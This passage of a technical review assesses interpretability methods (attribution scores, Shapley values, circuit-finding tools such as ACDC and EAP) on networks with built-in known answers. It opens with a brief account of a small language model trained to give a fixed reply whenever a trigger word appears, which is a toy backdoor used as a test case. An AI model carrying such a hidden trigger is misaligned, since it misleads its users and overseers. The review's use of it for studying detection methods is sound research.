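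Lee and colleagues also trained two copies of a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever the word "Bumfuzzle" appeared in a prompt. A method that removes parts of the prompt and measures the effect scored the word 1.000 in the more aggressively trained copy and 0.078 in the other. Both copies had learned the same rule from the same kind of data, so knowing the rule is not enough to tell which score is right.

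### A network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues avoid this doubt in their test environment, AttributionLab, by setting every weight by hand and designing the images to match. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the network's task is to identify the colour with the most pixels.

The network first has to recognise a colour, which it does with ReLU neurons (neurons that output zero for negative inputs). For whole numbers, the following combination outputs 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise:

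greater(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

For a whole number x, subtracting greater(x, 5) from greater(x, 4) gives 1 only if x is 5. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, so three such detectors can check it. The network adds their outputs and subtracts 2, which leaves 1 if all three match and 0 if only two do. Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour, and a final softmax turns the counts into probabilities.

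The answer key gives +1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of the other three colours, and 0 to the background. The signs are certain, but the sizes are simplified. In an image with 10 red, 8 blue and 5 green pixels, red has a probability of 87.6 per cent. Removing a blue pixel raises this to 94.6 per cent, while removing a green one raises it only to 87.9. The key gives both pixels −1, so a method that correctly reported this difference would lose points.

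Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a method's attribution fell on relevant pixels (precision) and how much of the correct attribution it recovered (recall). A method passed if its F1 score, which combines the two, was at least 0.5.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | passes differences from a baseline image back through the layers | passed when signs were ignored, failed on positive or negative pixels alone |
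| LIME | treats image segments as single inputs and fits a simple model to their effects | passed or failed depending on the program that drew the segments |
| Integrated gradients | averages gradients between a baseline image and the real one | failed with a black baseline, passed with the true background |
| Occlusion | covers small patches of the image | failed with black patches, passed with the true background |
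| GradCAM, IBA | use the activity of a hidden layer | passed for positive pixels, against a blurred answer key |
| ExPerturb | searches for a small region that preserves the output | passed for positive pixels, but with low precision |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because they describe the standard methods of 2023 and 2024, tested only on convolutional networks. The causes of the failures are likely to stay relevant for longer.

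Integrated gradients failed mainly because of a badly chosen baseline, the neutral input with which a method compares the real one. The baseline was black, (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same as the background colour, (20, 20, 20). But Zhang and colleagues had added channels that respond to any colour outside the designed set and feed into the counting layers at random, to imitate the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. Black activates these channels, but the dark grey background does not. The background therefore does help explain why the output differs from the output for a black image, and integrated gradients calculated that comparison correctly.

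The same channels also cast doubt on a popular way of evaluating attribution methods without an answer key. The experimenter changes pixels and compares the effect on the output with the scores. Insertion and deletion add or remove pixels in order of their scores and track how the output changes. Sensitivity-N changes randomly chosen sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output is correlated with the sum of their scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods by all three measures and compared the rankings with the one from the answer key:

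| Measure | Rank correlation with unfamiliar-colour channels | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With the channels active, integrated gradients ranked first of eight methods on both insertion and deletion but seventh when scored against the answer key. IBA ranked second against the answer key but seventh and eighth on insertion and deletion. Eight methods are too few to estimate correlations precisely, but these reversals are large enough to make rankings based on removing pixels hard to trust.

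### Unit tests for single behaviours

Programmers use unit tests to check one small function at a time. The XAI-Units package applies the idea to attribution, pairing synthetic tables of data with small hand-wired networks that each isolate one behaviour:

- **Weighted sum:** each input is multiplied by a fixed weight. The correct score is the weight times the input.
- **Cancellation:** a switch cancels the effect of another input. In a medical model, a normal temperature may stop being reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug against fever.
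- **Interaction:** a switch determines the weight of another input, as when a client's age determines how much salary counts towards a credit score.
- **Meaningful zero:** a value of 0 changes the output, like a heart rate of 0.
- **AND and OR:** the output is true if all inputs are true, or if at least one is.
- **Irrelevant inputs:** some inputs raise the raw scores of all classes equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they should get zero.
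- **Shattered gradients:** a tiny change in the input barely affects the output but greatly changes the gradient. There is no correct score here, so the test measures how much the attributions jump.

For most of these networks, Lee and colleagues calculate the correct score of an input by replacing it with a baseline, usually 0, and recording the change in output. This calculation is uncontroversial for the weighted sum, because each input's effect on the output doesn't depend on the other inputs.

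The printed formula does not work for the meaningful zero. Replacing an input of 0 with 0 changes nothing, so the input would get a score of 0 even though the paper argues that it deserves a nonzero one. The test makes sense only if the software uses a different baseline for those inputs.

The table shows the average squared error of each method on the hand-wired networks. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the inputs, and KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a linear model.

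| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

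Some of these errors are clearly faults. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same values, so KernelSHAP's much larger errors on cancellation, AND and OR must come mostly from poor estimation.

The test with irrelevant inputs has undisputed correct answers, which helped expose a software problem. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 in Captum, a widely used library. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applies to the final probabilities, although the original DeepLIFT paper recommends it for the raw scores. When they applied it to the raw scores, the error fell to zero.

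### Dividing the effect of an interaction

The errors on the interaction test are harder to interpret. Suppose the input x is 2 and the switch c is 1. The weight of x is 1 when c is 0 and 3 when c is 1, so the output is 3 · 2 = 6. The baseline is 0 for both inputs, which gives four possible outputs:

| | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 2 | 6 |

The benchmark removes x first, which lowers the output from 6 to 0, so x gets 6. Removing c then changes nothing because x is already gone, so c gets 0. Removing c first would lower the output from 6 to 2 and give c a score of 4, which leaves 2 for x. The Shapley value averages each input's scores over the two orders, which gives 4 to x and 2 to c.

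All three answers add up to 6. Alone, x contributes 2 and c contributes 0, and the other 4 points come from their interaction. The answers differ only in whether those 4 points go to x, go to c or are split equally.

For the cancellation test, the benchmark uses the opposite order. Suppose x adds 2 to the output, and c cancels this but has no effect by itself. The benchmark removes c first, which raises the output from 0 to 2, so c gets −2. Removing x then lowers the output back to 0, so x gets +2.

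| Rule | Interaction test | Cancellation test |
|---|---|---|
| Remove x, then c | **x = 6, c = 0** | x = 0, c = 0 |
| Remove c, then x | x = 2, c = 4 | **x = 2, c = −2** |
| Average both orders (Shapley value) | x = 4, c = 2 | x = 1, c = −1 |

The benchmark counts the answers in bold as correct. No single rule produces both, so a method that applied one rule consistently would lose points on at least one test. An exact Shapley calculation would lose points on both.

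Gradient methods lost points on the cancellation test because they gave zero to both inputs. Those zeros would have been correct under the order that the benchmark uses for interactions.

The published numbers fit this analysis reasonably well. In the cancellation example, the squared error per input is 4 for a method that gives zeros and 1 for the exact Shapley value. Lee and colleagues measured 0.175 for the gradient methods and 0.055 for Shapley sampling, a ratio of about three. So most of Shapley sampling's error on this test may reflect the choice of convention.

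Each order has advantages. Reporting +2 and −2 shows a doctor that the temperature reading and the drug have opposite effects, which two zeros would hide. In the interaction test, attributing the whole effect to x seems natural because c has no effect without x. But the benchmark gives age a score of zero, and a client who asks why their credit score is high may well want to know that age tripled the weight of the salary.

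A third convention, for AND and OR, divides the credit equally among the inputs that would have to change to flip the output. If two of ten inputs to an OR are true, each gets half. The Shapley value gives the same split, so the error of 0.010 for Shapley sampling is only sampling noise. Lee and colleagues provide no answer key for more complicated Boolean formulas because they found it too difficult to define a baseline.

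Integrated gradients' perfect score on the interaction test also depends on the wiring. If we write the output as x·(1 + 2c), integrated gradients gives 4 to x and 2 to c, just as the Shapley value does. The hand-wired network must therefore behave differently from this formula when c is between 0 and 1, although such values never occur in the data. On networks trained for the same task, integrated gradients no longer had a clear lead. Its error was 0.084 and Shapley sampling's was 0.074, with a spread of about 0.07 for both.

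Lee and colleagues defend zero as a generally accepted neutral baseline and note that most attribution methods need a baseline anyway. They do not claim to rank the methods definitively. They accept that results on hand-wired networks may not carry over to real ones, but argue that only synthetic models can guarantee that the network follows the intended rule. That is a good answer to the problem of known data, but it does not justify the different orders of removal. A fairer test would check the total for each interacting pair and score the interaction separately.

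AttributionLab has a similar problem in a second network, which counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. An image with 90 white pixels gives a remainder of 0, the same as a black image. Integrated gradients divides the difference between these two outputs equally among the white pixels, so each gets 0. But removing any one white pixel changes the output from 0 to 29, and the answer key gives every white pixel a 1.

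### Logical relevance

Another line of work uses logic instead of a baseline to define which inputs matter. A set of inputs is sufficient if keeping them at their current values guarantees the current prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any input from it would make it insufficient. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

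*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports a computer search through small Boolean functions that found some whose Shapley values contradict this definition. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, then proved that such functions exist for arbitrarily large numbers of inputs.

One example has four inputs. The output is 1 if x4 is 1 and exactly two of the first three inputs are 1. When all four inputs are 1, the output is 0. Fixing the first three inputs at 1 guarantees this output whatever x4 is, and no other minimal set of inputs does, so x4 is irrelevant. But x4 has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

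Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use an even smaller example, which is easy to check by hand:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Keeping x1 at 1 guarantees this output, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. An input's Shapley value is how much learning its value changes the average output, averaged over the orders in which we could learn the inputs. The average output is 0.75 if we know neither input, 1 if we know only x1, 1.25 if we know only x2, and 1 if we know both. Learning x1 first raises the average by 0.25 and learning it second lowers it by 0.25, so x1 gets a score of 0. Learning x2 first raises the average by 0.5 and learning it second changes nothing, so x2 gets 0.25, which is all of the credit, even though it is irrelevant.

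*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things by arguing that Shapley values would still mislead people who rely on them. It adds that, according to an influential 2010 justification for using Shapley values, any input with no influence on the prediction would get a score of zero.

The answer is right that the scores can be misread, but it does not show that the Shapley value violates its formal requirements. These require a score of zero only for an input that never changes the average output when added to any combination of the other inputs. In the four-input example, x4 does change the average: if we know nothing else, learning that x4 is 1 doubles the probability of an output of 1 from 3/16 to 3/8. Its score of 0.17 is a reasonable measure of how x4 shifts our expectations, but a bad guide to which inputs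 guarantee the prediction.

It is also unclear how often Shapley values and relevance disagree. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that at least 10 of the 256 possible functions of three inputs have an irrelevant input with a nonzero Shapley value. For five inputs, the guaranteed minimum is about 1 in 65,000. They call these lower bounds loose, so the true shares may be much higher. NeurIPS did not accept their paper in 2023, and the two researchers recommend that readers consult the public reviews.

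Létoffé and colleagues also show the same disagreement in continuous functions, which answers the possible objection that Boolean and other discrete functions are unlike the models people use. They quote a defence of SHAP, the most popular tool for estimating Shapley values, based on its effectiveness, its role in scientific discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations. They reply, correctly, that popularity does not establish rigour. However, neither the citations nor the counterexamples measure how often SHAP users reach wrong conclusions.

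The alternative keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value it divides among the inputs. A set of inputs has value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if not. In the two-input example, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. In the four-input example, the first three inputs get a third each and x4 gets 0.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked inputs under SHAP and under their own tool on trained classifiers, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small iris flower data set. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the smaller data sets. The comparison can't establish which tool is right, because nobody knows the correct scores for these classifiers.

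Like ordinary Shapley values, the corrected scores don't distinguish "x1 or x2" from "x1 and x2" when both inputs are 1, because each input gets 0.5 in both cases. The minimal sufficient sets do distinguish them, since "or" has two sets with one input each and "and" has a single set containing both.

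## What do transformers with known circuits show about circuit-finding methods?

The hand-wired networks described so far are small and built for simple tables and images. Methods that search for circuits in language models need a different test, because they score a transformer's attention heads, its neuron layers and the connections between them. Setting all those weights by hand would be laborious, so researchers write a program and either compile it into a transformer's weights or train a transformer until it follows the program.

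### Compiling a program into weights

The compiler is Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues presented in *Tracr* (2023). Its input is a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. One such program calculates, for each position in a sequence, what fraction of the symbols so far have been an x:

is_x = 1 if the symbol is "x", otherwise 0

previous = for each position, select that position and all earlier ones

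fraction = average of is_x over the selected positions

For the input "x a x", is_x is 1, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 2/3. Tracr turns the program into a transformer in four steps:

1. It works out which lines depend on which. Here, fraction needs both is_x and previous.
2. It reserves a separate slot in the residual stream (the running total that all layers read from and add to) for each quantity: the symbol, its position, is_x and fraction.
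3. It builds a component for each operation. Calculating is_x requires only one position at a time, so a block of neurons does it, reading the symbol's slot and writing 1 or 0 to the slot for is_x. Selecting and averaging take an attention head. The head gives equal attention to the selected positions and practically none to the others, so it collects the average of is_x and writes it to the slot for fraction.
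4. It places each component in a later layer than the ones it depends on and sets the remaining weights to zero.

The correct circuit for this network consists of the block of neurons, the attention head, and the connections they use. *Tracr* proposes such networks as test cases for interpretability tools, but says that nobody is ever likely to compile a full language model this way.

The weights also differ greatly from those of a trained network. In *INTERPBENCH* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, and that the program uses only a small part of the available activity. Compiled networks also lack superposition, in which several features share the same neurons. A method could therefore do well on a compiled network for reasons that would not help it on other networks. For example, weight magnitude alone would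 separate the working head from an unused one, because the unused head's weights are all zero.

### Training a network to follow a program

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that keep the known circuits but have more natural weights. Tracr programs supply the circuits for 85 of them, and the other follows a simplified version of GPT-2's name circuit. Each starts as an ordinary untrained transformer with some spare attention heads. The experimenters assign each step of the program to particular components, then train the network with a strict form of interchange intervention training.

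The fraction program shows how this works. Take two inputs, a base "a a x" and a source "x x a". The correct output for the base is 0, 0, 1/3. Training repeats three steps on many such pairs:

1. Run the program on the base, but replace is_x with its values from the source, which are 1, 1, 0. The program now outputs 1, 1, 2/3. Then run the network on the base, overwrite the neurons assigned to is_x with their activity from the source, and penalise any difference from 1, 1, 2/3.
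2. Run the network on the base and overwrite a component that has no role in the program with its activity from the source. Penalise any difference from the correct output for the base, 0, 0, 1/3.
3. Run the network on the base without any swap, and penalise any difference from the correct output.

The original method has only the first and third steps, so unassigned components can still affect the output. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should calculate 3x + 2. Suppose component A outputs 3x + 2, two unassigned components B and C output x and −x, and the network adds all three. Swapping A always has the predicted effect, because B and C cancel. But swapping B alone changes the answer, so B matters, contrary to the answer key, and the second step penalises this.

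In the networks trained with the original method, several components outside the circuit had large effects on the output. With the strict version, in 12 of the 16 models tested, each component outside the circuit changed 0 per cent of outputs, to the nearest per cent. In the other four, the outside component with the largest effect changed 9 per cent. Components inside the circuits usually changed most or all outputs.

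The weights were also much closer to those of an ordinarily trained network. For the fraction program, one layer's weight distribution had a KL divergence of 0.16 from the ordinary network's, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network.

### The 2024 ranking on InterpBench

To score a circuit-finding method, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues treat every connection in the circuit as a true case and every other connection as a false one. Each method ranks the connections, and its ranking gets an AUROC. They compared five methods on the 16 models:

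- ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, removing one connection at a time and keeping those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to connections instead of components.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs.
- Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as many components as possible while preserving the output.
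- The edge version of subnetwork probing does the same with connections.

ACDC performed best overall. The effect size in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Compared with ACDC | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
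| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.541 | 0.028 |

Oddly, the smaller difference in the last two rows is the significant one. The paper names a test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but with 16 models and an effect size of 0.541, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7. The published values fit a paired test, which compares the two methods on each model separately. A paired test is the better choice here because some circuits are harder to find than others. However, the paper makes ten comparisons without correcting for their number, so the evidence that ACDC beats the edge version of subnetwork probing is weak. The paper also concludes from the p-value of 0.099 that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but 16 models are too few to establish that.

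EAP clearly did worse than the edge version of subnetwork probing. The p-value was 0.00003, the smallest that a paired test on 16 models can give, so EAP scored lower on every model.

Tests on a known circuit settled a comparison between ACDC and subnetwork probing that hand-labelled circuits had left open. Earlier tests, which relied mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out in trained models, found the two methods about equally good. The labels for one of those circuits, the name circuit in GPT-2, are doubtful. When Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues lesioned GPT-2's components one at a time, some labelled as outside the circuit had larger effects than some labelled as inside it. Lesioning the first block of neurons changed 99.9 per cent of outputs, yet the usual labels don't include that block in the circuit because the original study had not examined it.

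These rankings are two years old, and all the models are tiny. The paper defends their size by calling the benchmark a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails here will not give faithful results on large language models either. EAP's failure doesn't fit that argument well, because EAP relies on gradients and the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because the researchers had trained them until every swap gave the right answer. EAP may therefore have failed because of how the networks were trained. It has done much better on trained language models.

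### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The benchmark *MIB* (2025), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, tests circuit-finding methods on four trained language models and on one small transformer, trained in the style of InterpBench, that has a known circuit for the name task.

The trained models have no answer key, so the benchmark measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is patched from a second prompt:

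faithfulness = (margin of the circuit − margin of the empty circuit) ÷ (margin of the full model − margin of the empty circuit)

The margin is the difference in raw scores between the two competing answers. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit's margin in favour of the right answer is as large as the full model's. Each method produces circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections upwards. Its distance score is the average gap between these circuits' faithfulness and 1, so a lower score is better.

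This measure cannot replace an answer key for redundant components, because a circuit that contains R1 but not R2 can still have a faithfulness of 1. A method even gets a slightly better distance score if it leaves R2 out, because the score improves when a circuit reaches 1 with fewer connections.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, gradient averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
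| EAP, average replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimal replacement | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, patching from a second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, gradient averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Similarity of vectors (IFR) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching of components, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
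| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

All the columns in the table are for the name task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with the gradient averaged over inputs does best overall, but on the known circuit it scored below plain EAP. The version of EAP-IG at the top of the table is the one InterpBench tested, so its lead over EAP agrees with the 2024 result.

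Exact patching gave the most surprising result. It measures the true effect of each connection, which EAP only estimates, and it had the lowest distance on GPT-2. But on the known circuit it came last, with an AUROC of 0.28, well below chance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effect of patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of patching several together. However, too few examples would normally push an AUROC towards 0.5. A value of 0.28 means that the true connections tended to rank below the false ones, so something systematic must have gone wrong. One possibility is that many true connections push against the right answer and so get large negative scores, which a ranking from highest to lowest would put at the bottom.

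The AUROC and the distance don't reliably agree on which methods are better. Across the ten methods, excluding the random ranking, the rank correlation between performance on the known circuit and performance on GPT-2 is −0.03, compared with 0.65 for Qwen-2.5. Much of the difference comes from exact patching, since leaving it out raises the GPT-2 correlation to about 0.35. The correlations compare different networks as well as different measures, so a low one doesn't show that the distance score is wrong.

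The choice of replacement value explains part of the disagreement. EAP does slightly better on the known circuit with average or optimal replacement than with patching from a second prompt, but it does much worse with those replacements on GPT-2 when scored by distance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues had expected patching to score better by distance, because the distance score also patches from a second prompt.

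Small differences in the AUROC column may be due to chance, because the scores come from a single model. The random ranking, for example, scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

Most later work has not tested methods on transformers with known circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, late 2025) reported on a public competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another recalculated EAP-IG scores on repeated samples of the data and discarded connections whose score kept changing sign. A third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections.

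The best submissions matched or slightly improved on the earlier distances. On GPT-2, all three teams reached 0.02. The path method worked less well on Qwen-2.5, where its distance of 0.57 was not far from the 0.72 of a random ranking. The published results don't include scores for any of the submissions on the known circuit, so the competition doesn't show whether the new methods find more of the true connections.

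In practice, researchers have settled on gradient methods. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer 13 circuit-finding algorithms in one library and recommend EAP-IG as the default. They have tested seven of the 13 only on GPT-2's name task. They also warn that changing the replacement value used to measure faithfulness can reverse the ranking of methods, as earlier research had found. An AUROC against a known circuit avoids this problem because it compares each method's importance ranking with that circuit and needs no further lesions.

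### Do the known circuits contain redundant parts?

Both benchmarks count a connection as either in or out of the circuit. Neither reports separately how well methods find redundant, complementary or standby parts, so finding that out requires looking at the circuits themselves.

Many of InterpBench's circuits are probably too small to contain a pair of any kind. For eight of the 16 models in the 2024 ranking, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues report the same effect for every circuit component, whether they replaced its activity with the average or with zero. This is probably because those circuits have only one component, which fits the programs they implement. For example, checking whether a word has an odd or even number of letters requires looking at only one position, which a single block of neurons can do.

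The fraction program has two components in series, so neither works without the other. Swapping either one changed nearly every output, and swapping both cannot change more than all of them, so J is about 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, as for a complementary pair. Another program subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening brackets, so its two parts are additive. Programs like these let a benchmark test complementary and additive parts, but not redundant ones.

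The training rules out automatic standbys for the circuit's own components, unless the program itself includes them. Suppose an outside component D took over whenever the circuit component T failed. The first training step swaps T's activity and requires the output to change as the program predicts, so the network would be penalised if D restored the original output. The simplified name circuit in InterpBench does not include the backup name movers that make GPT-2 hard to analyse. Manual standbys could still exist, because nothing in the training stops an idle head from being a possible substitute for a working one. The answer key would list such a head as outside the circuit, along with components like N.

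Components outside the circuit could also back each other up. The second training step for the 16 models swapped only one outside component at a time. If two did the same job, swapping either one would change nothing and training would not penalize the network, just as single lesions miss R1 and R2.

The paper's own checks give some reason to suspect this. One check replaced all the outside components with their average activity at once, which should have been harmless. In the 14 models that sort inputs into classes, accuracy then ranged from 63.2 to 100 per cent, and only two models stayed at 100. One model fell to 64.1 per cent, although replacing any single outside component had no measurable effect. A redundant group of components produces this pattern.

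There are at least two other explanations. The averages may have put the network into a state that never occurred in training, which is the explanation Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues favour. Or each outside component may have too small an effect to change the answer alone, but together they may change it. Replacing the activity of all the outside components with their activity on another input, instead of their average, would rule out the first explanation.

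The two models that output a number did even worse. When every component outside the circuit was replaced by its average, the fraction model got no outputs right to within 0.05. It got 84.1 per cent right only when the tolerance was raised to 0.25, a quarter of the range that a fraction can take. The circuit in the answer key is involved in the calculation, but it isn't accurate without some contribution from the rest of the network.

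Replacing a single outside component with zero can also change the output. In the bracket model, half of the outside components changed at least 75 per cent of outputs when zeroed individually. Strict training requires only that an outside component contribute the same amount on every input, and a zero lesion removes that constant contribution. The answer key therefore covers only the information that components carry about the input, and a method that uses zero lesions may score lower because it also measures constant contributions.

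After the 2024 ranking, the researchers changed the training, which the paper says was to prevent "backup behavior". For 69 newer models, each outside component has a 50 per cent chance of being included in each swap, and all the chosen components are swapped together. Any two outside components that back each other up are therefore swapped at the same time in a quarter of the steps.

A circuit may also contain redundant parts. In InterpBench's name model, each step of the circuit is assigned to a whole layer of four attention heads. Training swaps the layer as a unit, so the heads in it may duplicate one another, depend on one another or do nothing, and the answer key doesn't record which. The same is true of the smaller parts of a single head in the other models.

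The answer key also conflicts with the lesion results for the model that copies its input unchanged. This model seems to have two circuit components. Swapping one changed every output, while swapping the other changed none. A method that gives the second component a score of zero matches the lesion result but is marked down against the answer key.

On the name task, swapping a component of GPT-2's circuit changed 2.8 per cent of outputs on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for components outside the circuit. In InterpBench's transformer for the same task, swapping a circuit component changed between 48 and 100 per cent of outputs, depending on the component, while swapping one outside the circuit changed at most 0.1 per cent. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out or more redundant. If they are right, the known circuits lack the property that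 causes circuit-finding methods the most trouble.

### Separating AND, OR and additive gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* tests that property directly, on a much smaller network. The test network is a transformer with a single layer and two attention heads, whose outputs are fixed at 1. The final step adds the two outputs to give x and applies one of three formulas:

AND: ReLU(x − 1)

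OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ADDER: ReLU(x), with the second head's output raised to 1.5

With both heads working, x is 2 and the AND and OR gates both output 1. Lesioning one head reduces x to 1, so the AND gate outputs 0 and the OR gate still outputs 1. The heads are a complementary pair for the AND gate and a redundant pair for the OR gate.

The researchers ran ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning, a method that learns a mask over connections, by noising (starting from the intact network) and by denoising (starting from the lesioned one). All three found both heads of the ADDER gate either way. For the other gates, they found:

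| Method | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | both heads | one head | one head | both heads |
| EdgePruning | both heads | one head | one head | both heads |
| EAP | both heads | neither | neither | both heads |

EAP misses a whole gate for the same reason the gradient missed R1 and R2. The OR gate is flat at x = 2, where noising starts, and the AND gate is flat at x = 0, where denoising starts.

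ACDC keeps only one head of the OR gate, just as any greedy search keeps only one of R1 and R2. Which head ACDC keeps depends on the search order, while for EdgePruning it depends on the mask's starting values.

This test is clean and has a known answer, but it is easy because the network has only two heads, no irrelevant components and no other gates that could interfere. The result confirms what follows from the definitions, but it cannot show how often the methods would succeed in a larger network.

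The paper then sorts connections by gate, comparing a noising circuit with a denoising circuit as *Navigating by Old Maps* does. Connections found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. In the eight-component example, single-component noising finds C, T, S1 and S2, while denoising finds C, T, R1 and R2, so the comparison correctly labels S1 and S2 as AND, R1 and R2 as OR, and C and T as ADDER. This method doesn't require lesioning pairs, but when there are several pairs, it doesn't show which components are partners. In a transformer, knowing which connections lead to the same component helps identify them.

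The sorting mislabels some connections when the circuits come from a greedy search such as ACDC. In the example, ACDC with noising also keeps one of the redundant pair, say R2, and ACDC with denoising also keeps one of the complementary pair, say S2. Both circuits then contain R2 and S2, so the comparison labels them ADDER and leaves R1 and S1 without their partners. By the paper's analysis of the two-head network, this should happen to one connection of every OR gate and one of every AND gate. Yet the paper uses ACDC to map the gates in GPT-2.

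The paper also assumes that the two circuits are best aligned when they have the same number of connections. If they do, the comparison must give as many AND connections as OR connections, because removing the shared connections from two circuits of equal size leaves the same number in each. If the example had a second redundant pair, denoising would find six components and noising four. To make the circuits equal in size, the experimenter would have to drop two correct components from the larger or add two irrelevant ones to the smaller. The paper reports that ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of AND and OR connections in GPT-2, but this may only reflect how the circuits were matched.

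The GPT-2 results are still plausible. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For instance, the heads that continue a repeated pattern needed input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that look at the previous word. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups. Removing one connection from a supposed OR gate did little damage, and removing a second connection from a supposed AND gate added little to the damage from the first. These checks use the same kind of removal that produced the labels, so they are not independent evidence.

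Combining noising and denoising also made the results depend less on the random seed. The researchers built 30 circuits with different seeds and counted the connections on which each pair disagreed. For EdgePruning on the name task with 1,000 connections per circuit, pairs from noising alone disagreed on about 90 more connections on average than pairs from the combined search. A search that keeps only one of R1 and R2 may keep a different one each time, which can't happen if it keeps both. The combined circuits were no more faithful than the usual ones, and the paper acknowledges that its contribution is mainly theoretical.

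### Writing a fact into chosen weights

Experimenters can also assign a known role to a few neurons in a realistic, full-sized language model. They choose the neurons, freeze all other weights, and train the chosen ones until the model can complete a sentence it could not complete before. The method being tested then ranks all the neurons, and it scores higher when more of the chosen ones are near the top.

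The change was certainly made in the chosen neurons, but other components may also matter. Later components have to carry the new fact to the output, and lesioning one of them can erase the fact just as thoroughly. A method that ranks such a component high gets a lower score, even though the ranking correctly reflects the damage. The test's negative labels are therefore less certain than its positive ones.

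The test also doesn't establish what role each chosen neuron plays. Training may have stored the fact in one of them, split it among several that are all needed, or stored it more than once. Lesioning one neuron at a time would find the neurons in the first two cases but could miss all of them in the third. The experimenter would have to measure J or lesion larger groups after training to know which case applies, as in any other trained network.

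## Is the built-in structure the only right answer, and do trained networks resemble it?

Tests on constructed networks compare a method's result with what the designer built. Two objections remain even if the designer made no mistakes. A method may find a different explanation that fits the network equally well, and trained networks may contain few components with roles as clear as those in the eight-component example.

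### How many circuits fit one small network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated the first objection by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the XOR of two inputs. The researchers tested every possible circuit in it by removing everything outside the circuit, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer on every test input.

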